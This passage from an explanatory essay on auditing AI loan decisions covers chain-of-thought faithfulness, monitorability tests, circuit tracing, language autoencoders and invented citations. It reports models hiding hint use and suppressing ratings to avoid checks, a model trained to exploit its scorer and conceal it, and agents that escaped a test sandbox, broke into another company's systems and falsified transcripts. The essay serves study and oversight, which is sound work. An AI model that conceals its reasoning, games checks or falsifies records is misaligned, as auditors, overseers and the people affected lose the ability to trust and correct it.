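A bank can run another test without access to the model's weights. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model rate how much each part of a case influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester then replaces one part at a time and measures its real influence as the share of replacements that change the answer.

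In their example, a model predicts which of two candidates a manager will hire for a job that requires punctuality. One is a white man who arrives on time, and the other is a Black woman who has more experience but arrives five minutes late. The model predicts that the manager will hire the man, and it rates the influence of the candidates' identity at 0.1 and that of the job requirements at 0.9. Changing the man's race and gender does not change the answer, so the real influence of identity is 0. Removing the punctuality requirement reverses the answer, so the real influence of the job requirements is 1.

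Every replacement requires another run of the model, so a tester with a limited budget might check mainly the factors that the model rates as important. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule rewards concealment. Each check compares the model's rating with a slightly noisy measurement, so a high rating makes a check more likely, and the model will probably lose some points when checked. The model can avoid the checks by rating everything at zero. When the researchers explained the scoring to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between honest and suppressed ratings when the rule changed.

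Their remedy is to choose some of the factors to test without regard to the model's ratings. A regulator testing Nora's refusal should therefore vary not only the missed payments but also some details that the chain of thought never mentions, such as her postcode. Even then, changing one detail at a time may not reveal how details interact, for example if missed payments count against applicants only when their income is also low.

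### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This could happen if a hint leads the model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. A chain of thought that gives the argument but not the hint is incomplete, yet it may describe much of what produced the answer.

Barez and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They regard a text that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false", as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one but left out its lookup table. They call a text "actively misleading" only if it describes a different decision process from the real one. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example when they traced a network's activity as it solved a trigonometry problem with the planted hint "the answer is 4". The model worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value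 of 0.8 because that would give 4, but its written derivation made 4 appear to follow from the earlier steps.

An engineer can still learn something from a chain of thought that is merely incomplete. That is less reassuring for Nora, because the bank may have had no right to consider the omitted factor.

Another reply is that on a hard enough problem, the text is part of the computation. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished such text from rationalisation, and found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the text to do the task.

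This argument is little help to Nora, because a model can refuse a loan without working anything out in writing, as Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiments showed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that even text the model needs to write may be uninformative, since the model can need the extra calculation from writing more tokens while the words do not reflect that calculation.

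Models can also do more and more without written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the length of maths problem that a model can solve half the time without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a length of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A task that once required a model to write out its reasoning may not require it a year later.

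Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested 18 leading models and found that the models' explanations of their own behavior help people or programs predict what the models will do. They call this "a positive case for faithfulness". If the model's chain of thought gives missed payments as the reason for rejecting Nora, an observer would expect the model to approve the same file without them, and the bank could test this by running that file. This standard is practical, but explanations that help on average can still mislead in a single case such as Nora's.

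### What monitoring requires

A chain of thought can also be useful to someone who doesn't treat it as a full account. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a stated property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text or actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a set of tests for it developed at OpenAI. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor may be asked whether a hint changed the first model's answer, which steps that model took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheats the tests it is supposed to pass.

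The score is called g-mean² and multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor catches 80% of the answers that a hint changed and clears 90% of the others, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the changed answers but clears none of the others, so it scores 0. According to OpenAI, monitors that read the chain of thought do substantially better in these tests than monitors that see only actions and final outputs.

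A monitor can be useful without finding every cause in the text, as long as revealing sentences appear often enough. A bank that screens thousands of chains of thought for mentions of religion may discover that its model has a problem, even if most of the affected texts don't mention it. But finding no mentions would not prove that religion had no effect on the model's output in Nora's case.

Barez and colleagues' survey found 217 papers that depended on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. Of these, 186 did so as part of their method, for example to diagnose errors, and 31 did so for safety, for example to detect deception or to argue that a system was ready for use. Among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, the share was 14 of 37. These counts are estimates because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. Barez and colleagues count all 217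 as needing faithfulness, which may be too strict for the 31 safety papers, because a system could detect deception from reasoning that is only monitorable.

### Evidence for one property and not the other

Li and colleagues ran two experiments to show that faithfulness does not imply monitorability, or the reverse. In the first, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether its reasoning contained a particular step, such as identifying a flaw. The probes worked well, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been detecting what the model was reading rather than how it reached its answer.

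The researchers then neutralised the pattern of activity that a probe had associated with identifying a flaw, and ran the model again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they neutralised random patterns. This suggests that the activity behind the written step affected the answer.

Next, a jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It chose the right rating 42% of the time for DeepSeek-14B. Rating every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury rated only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

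The jury unanimously accepted one mistaken analysis, which claimed that a program would reserve too little memory because of null characters, the characters that mark the end of a piece of text. The reserved memory was enough, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Two people who rated the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.56), while the jury's kappa with either of them was about 0.15.

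In the second experiment, models answered factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that had not. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the experiment did not show that the reasoning helped the monitor. Seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this failure does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful or that no such mechanism exists.

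These results are only weak support for the principle. In the first experiment, the effect on verdicts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and a better jury might have caught the errors. In the second, nobody established whether the text was faithful. But the principle needs little experimental support, because a true account can be too technical for the person who has to check it, and a monitor can reach the right verdict without using the account.

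Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should state which property they mean, what material they examined and which links in the argument they tested. Under this rule, Nora's bank could report that its monitor had read a summary of the reasoning and found no mention of religion. The bank would also have to say that it had assumed, without testing, that the model's reasoning includes what influences the model.

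### What outside reviewers can see

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model and read its raw chain of thought. With many commercial models, outsiders get a summary or only the answer. Davies and Bearman describe two legitimate reasons for companies to withhold the text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

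A final answer can leave out influences that appear in the reasoning. Among the changed answers in Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. If Nora's bank gave her only the final answer, she would probably not learn of an influence that appeared in the reasoning.

Summaries aren't always available either. The AI Security Institute found that the interface for ordinary users supplied them inconsistently for Astra, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

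Some evaluators get raw chains of thought. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, received them from developers in a pilot project in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when a particular assessment warrants it. Davies and Bearman recommend access for qualified outsiders, including governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. They also want these people to see relevant details of a model's architecture, because a model may do much of its reasoning outside the chain of thought it writes. Nora would not qualify for this access, and an auditor hired by her bank might not either.

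### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. The company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on Guan and colleagues' tests, without encouraging either model to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

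The gap remained in a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". The information that the testers added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that information. Yet Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young, by contrast, found more acknowledgements in the reasoning than in the answers. A reviewer should read both the reasoning and the answer when both are available.

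The AI Security Institute also tested how well Astra follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though less reliably when it reasoned at length. Astra's ability to control its reasoning text makes that text weaker evidence of what it would have written otherwise, though it does not show that Astra hides anything. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

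OpenAI released Astra despite these findings. It pointed to other tests in which the model respected safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor. It also said it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well. Davies and Bearman conclude that public reporting alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

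They also examined what Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. Anthropic's system cards include scores for unfaithful reasoning. The company still finds it, though less often in its more powerful models. Anthropic also reported slightly more control over the chain of thought in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but called its reasoning legible and informative. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports, although its researchers have published on the subject elsewhere.

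Davies and Bearman compared the three companies' disclosures on five points: outside access, readability, faithfulness, how often monitors catch harmful behaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them catch it. They rated all three companies as complete on the last point and partial on the other four. The companies define and measure these properties differently, and mostly rely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Training can make reasoning text less informative, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training for every major release. Nora's bank would need these scores each time its supplier updated the model, since results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

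## Can a mechanistic explanation serve as evidence for an auditor?

An auditor who distrusts the written reasons for Nora's refusal could ask the model's maker for evidence from inside the network. This might reveal an influence that the chain of thought left out, such as her religion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for producing such evidence and reported how often it fails.

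### From activity to a graph

While a network processes text, each of its artificial neurons has a level of activity, or activation. The same neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network to imitate part of the first. They call the units of this substitute features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6. Training minimises

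reconstruction error + penalty for active features

Without the penalty, the substitute could use all its features at once, and nobody could read the result. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active per token.

The researchers then take a single prompt and trace how the active features affect one another and the next token. They call the result an attribution graph. Each link in it has a strength:

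strength of link = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a feature for missed payments has an activity of 4, and its connection to a feature for risky borrowers has a weight of 0.5. The link adds 2 to the second feature's input, which is the sum of all its incoming links. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and still explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. People then name the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

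The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a feature's activity inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

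In Nora's case, the supplier might predict that suppressing the features for missed payments would change the output from "decline" to "approve". If the output were still "decline", the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. It is quite likely to be incomplete, since Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they investigated.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

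When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, it estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit separately. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which provides the estimate. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of the features for the 6 in 36. The model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit of the correct answer but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The rough estimate stayed mostly intact, as the graph predicted. Reversing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, which ends in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against taking this kind of arithmetic too literally.

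The lookup feature also appeared in texts that contain no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. It added 36 to 1959 to get 1995, using the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is a working part of the model and not a peculiarity of one prompt.

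The model's own description of carrying the one matches none of this. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the conversation where the model gave that description, and found the same features active. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. Barez and colleagues note that only methods with access to the network's internals can detect such an omission, because the written account is coherent and agrees with the answer.

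Addition is an unusually easy case because the researchers could plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly what it responded to. When they had only example texts, they thought the lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible loan application, so a supplier could label a feature "missed payments" when it actually responds to illness or something else that often accompanies missed payments.

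### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the loss occurs in the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also ran the substitute for a small 18-layer model on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original's in half of the tests, which excluded tokens that the original had predicted with high confidence.

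The researchers add corrections, called error nodes, to make the substitute match the original on a given prompt. These affect other parts of the graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace them to a cause. One sample graph scored 0.80 for completeness, a measure of how much of the important input comes from features rather than error nodes. It scored 0.61 on a stricter measure that counts only complete explanations. In a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

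The graphs also omit much of what attention does. In a language model, attention moves information from one token to another, and the graphs show what it moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question asking what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model also answered with a letter, so a graph of Nora's refusal in that format might leave out the part she cares about.

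The explanation also leaves out inactive features, unless researchers already suspect they matter and add them by hand. If the model usually excuses payments missed through illness but did not excuse Nora's, the reason may be that a feature that should have been active was not.

Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on their method for safety audits. They see a very significant likelihood that it would miss the computation that matters, so a search that finds no problem is weak evidence that there is none. If suppressing features for religion reversed Nora's refusal, the auditor would have strong evidence of discrimination, but failing to find such features would prove as little as Li and colleagues' failure to isolate a compact mechanism.

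### Rival circuits

More than one explanation may pass the same tests, so passing them does not single one out. This is the identifiability objection. A circuit is a set of features or neurons, with the links between them, that produces some behaviour. Suppose one proposed circuit leads from missed payments to the refusal of Nora's application, and another leads there from her postcode. If people in her postcode also tend to miss payments, both circuits may fit every application the supplier tried.

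In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and incompatible algorithms that each fitted the same network.

Large models raise a further doubt, because the substitute may have a different structure from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of substitute on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One had separate features for each layer and showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The other allowed a feature to affect many layers at once, and reduced the chain to the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model works through the chain. The researchers acknowledge that even a substitute that accurately reproduced the original's activity might do so by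 a different mechanism.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, press this objection but also partly answer it. When researchers swapped Texas for California, the original model itself answered Sacramento. A substitute that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that fail to appear. They conclude that interventions reduce the problem without removing it, because the features researchers manipulate still belong to the substitute.

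The strength of this reply depends on how demanding the interventions are. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect they measured when they switched the first feature off. Their predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the choice of layers that gave the largest effect. Such tests can refute a bad explanation but may not show which of two fairly good ones is better.

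Méloux and colleagues discuss another reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Such an explanation is enough for an engineer repairing a fault, and for an auditor who asks only whether religion affected the decision, provided that all the rival circuits include religion. But it can't show whether the decision depended on Nora's missed payments or her postcode. For that, the auditor needs an intervention whose predicted result differs between the two circuits, such as suppressing only the postcode features.

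### Reading the network directly

Some researchers would rather do without a substitute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too early. The people who studied one early image network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In an improved design with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader claim about language models as a working hypothesis.

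In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the neurons of open-weight models on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Using the model's own neurons removes the doubt about whether a substitute matches the model, but several circuits built from those neurons could still fit the same tests.

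In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small language models to be readable by forcing nearly all the weights to zero. One model had to close a string of text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found that one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention component copied the type to the end of the string. This small circuit still did the task when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit.

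These weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nora's bank is unlikely to use that much computation to meet Rudin's demand for a model people can follow.

### Translating activity into text

An auditor might find a sentence easier to use than a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to work as a pair. The first receives the activity from one layer of the model under study, at one token, and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activity. The researchers score the pair by

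share recovered = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activity

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the share recovered is 0.7. The paper's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, so the researchers first train the pair on summaries written by another Claude model and then penalise the writer for moving too far from that style.

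The descriptions have led to discoveries. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model replied, even where nothing in the message suggested it. This led the team to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

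In another test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A log of the same exchange would have shown only that the model had received the tool's result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the training data. But the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system, so an auditor who picked that layer might have cleared the model.

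The descriptions often contain false details about the text the model was reading, and training did not reduce this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable than claims that appear once. An auditor could catch an invented bankruptcy by checking Nora's file. A claim that the model considered her unreliable is harder to check because the file cannot confirm or refute it.

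Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that text can identify an activation without explaining it. Their example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may need only the first claim to recreate the activation. Someone could then replace the other claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might barely change. Training rewards a description for allowing the activation to be recreated, whether or not it describes the activation's role correctly.

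Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a partial answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited a description of the model's activity so that it referred to a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the description identified something that influenced the choice, but reply that it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or simply a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

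*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) also gives reason for caution. The post counts a description as implausible if, for example, it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, but does not call it false, because it might still capture something in the computation. When training began with a writer that produced implausible descriptions, the plausible share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When training began with a better writer, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6%. If larger models behave the same way, the readable style of a description depends more on how training starts than on what the network is doing.

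Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are least available where people most want these tools, such as the search for hidden motives. Loan decisions are easier to check. If a description mentions Nora's religion, the bank can remove it from her application and rerun the model. The description would be useful even if its wording were partly wrong, because the auditor can use it to decide what to test.

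### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal of interpretability as something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. By December of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from a similar ambition, reverse-engineering whole networks, to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them, as the team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

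Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was having more success translating a model's activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

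The change came about partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved, and these investigations often depend on knowing what influenced a model when it acted. An auditor needs to know much the same thing. Nora's auditor should not expect a complete diagram of her refusal soon, but might get an answer to a narrower question, such as whether the model represented her religion when it processed the application.

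### Who could check the evidence

To repeat the supplier's tests, an auditor needs the model's weights, the exact text of Nora's application as the model received it, a trained substitute or autoencoder, and the skill to interpret the results. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually grasp the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer, and someone has to pay to train the substitute beforehand.

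Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to a model's inputs and outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden behaviour, and study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to know how the developer built and trained the model. They suggested companies could protect their secrets by giving auditors a restricted interface or a secure place to work, backed by legal agreements.

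*Frontier AI Auditing* reported that, in practice, outsiders often can only query a model. An incident in July 2026 suggests that even invited investigators may not have that much access. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

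Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. Someone may still have looked inside the model, but the outside investigators had to rely heavily on text that the agents had tried to alter. Even incomplete evidence from the network's activity would have been valuable, because the agents could not change it by editing a transcript.

Auditors can examine an open-weight model without its maker's permission. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and ready-made autoencoders for several popular open-weight models. If Nora's bank had used such a model and kept her exact input, an independent specialist could examine the refusal, though Nora would still need someone to pay the specialist.

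With a private model, the supplier would have to run the tests itself, and it has an interest in the result. The auditor can make it harder for the supplier to skew the tests by having it write down its feature labels and predictions before any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues similarly fix their labels and groups before they measure the effects. The auditor could then choose some of the interventions and watch whether the output changes from "decline" to "approve". This takes far less expertise than building the graph, although the auditor would still need a specialist to judge whether the feature labelled "missed payments" represents missed payments.

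## Do cited sources support the answer, and did the system rely on them?

Nora can't test a claim about features in a network, but she can open a document that her bank cites. She or another reviewer then needs to check separately whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether it is authoritative and still in force, and whether the model used it or attached it afterwards. A real judgment may not say what the letter claims, an accurate quotation may come from a repealed law, and a current and relevant source may have had no effect on the answer.

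### Sources that do not exist

On 11 August 2026, the customs commissioner in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics. The order cited two judgments of India's Supreme Court that Quanta said appeared in no law report or database. Quanta asked for copies on 1 September but did not get them. On 30 October, the Bombay High Court quashed the order and sent the case back to the commissioner. In *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order...*, Joshi reports that Quanta's lawyer described the two judgments as possible AI hallucinations.

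The court quashed the commissioner's order by consent, meaning the customs department agreed to give it up and the judges did not have to rule on Quanta's claims. Kerry Thornhill points out in Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* that the court's order does not record that the judges looked up the citations or that the department admitted using AI. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the commissioner's order was written. It is better evidence of how a public citation helps a challenger, because Quanta could check the two judgments without access to anything inside the department.

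India's Supreme Court had gone further in a similar case on 2 September. A customs official in Surat had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown, and the High Court of Gujarat had upheld it. Justice Datta (2026) records in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* that the Supreme Court looked up the official's citations itself. It found that some cases did not exist or had fake citations, while others were real but did not establish what the official said they did. The court cancelled the penalty and ordered a different officer to decide the matter afresh.

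Datta quoted an earlier ruling that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", however small a part they played in it. A court that follows this rule need not measure how much the official relied on a fake case. Courts have quashed other Indian officials' orders for this reason. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) describes one example, a tax officer's order that the Gujarat High Court quashed in August.

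Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and other hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell during the year from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and does not consider the total very high. The database leaves out fake citations that no court has written about, and includes some cases where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The actual number of filings with invented citations is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

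Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them, although anyone could have searched online for the cited papers.

### Measuring support

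A source that exists may still say something else. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measure this with two figures:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole sentence but all of its citations together do. Suppose Nora's letter has four sentences and five citations.

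| Sentence | Citations | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| "You missed two card payments last spring." | Credit report, lending policy | The report supports the sentence. The policy is irrelevant to it. |
| "Repayments would take 47% of your income, and our limit is 40%." | Bank statements, lending policy | The statements show the 47% and the policy sets the 40% limit. |
| "Our policy makes no exception for illness." | Lending policy | The policy contains such an exception. |
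| "Customers with records like yours often fail to repay." | None | There is no source to open. |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Three of the five citations (the credit report in the first sentence and both sources in the second) count as support, so precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The bank could raise recall by citing every document it holds in every sentence, but precision would fall sharply.

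Both figures give every sentence the same weight. The false sentence about illness could decide Nora's review, yet a much longer letter containing it could still have a recall of 95%. The uncited sentence lowers recall even if it is true.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. People compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied closely from their sources, which keeps citations accurate but often produces text that does not answer the question.

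In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions using SourceCheckup, a program that splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to compare each statement with the cited sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers had at least one part that the sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. The failure rate is higher for whole answers partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If each of ten statements independently had a 95% chance of support, about 40% of answers would still fail (1 − 0.95^10).

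More recent tests cover research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked each citation. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

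When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the errors.

These scores may be somewhat too low. A language model checked the citations and failed any it was uncertain about. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Because results vary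 so much with the method, Nora's bank would have to test its own letters.

A missing or wrong citation doesn't always mean the sentence is false. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Agents that dealt with one document at a time made few mistakes, while most others made many. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as repeating a fact correctly from the notes but dropping its source. Telling this agent to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised recall by about five percentage points.

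### Claims that go further than their sources

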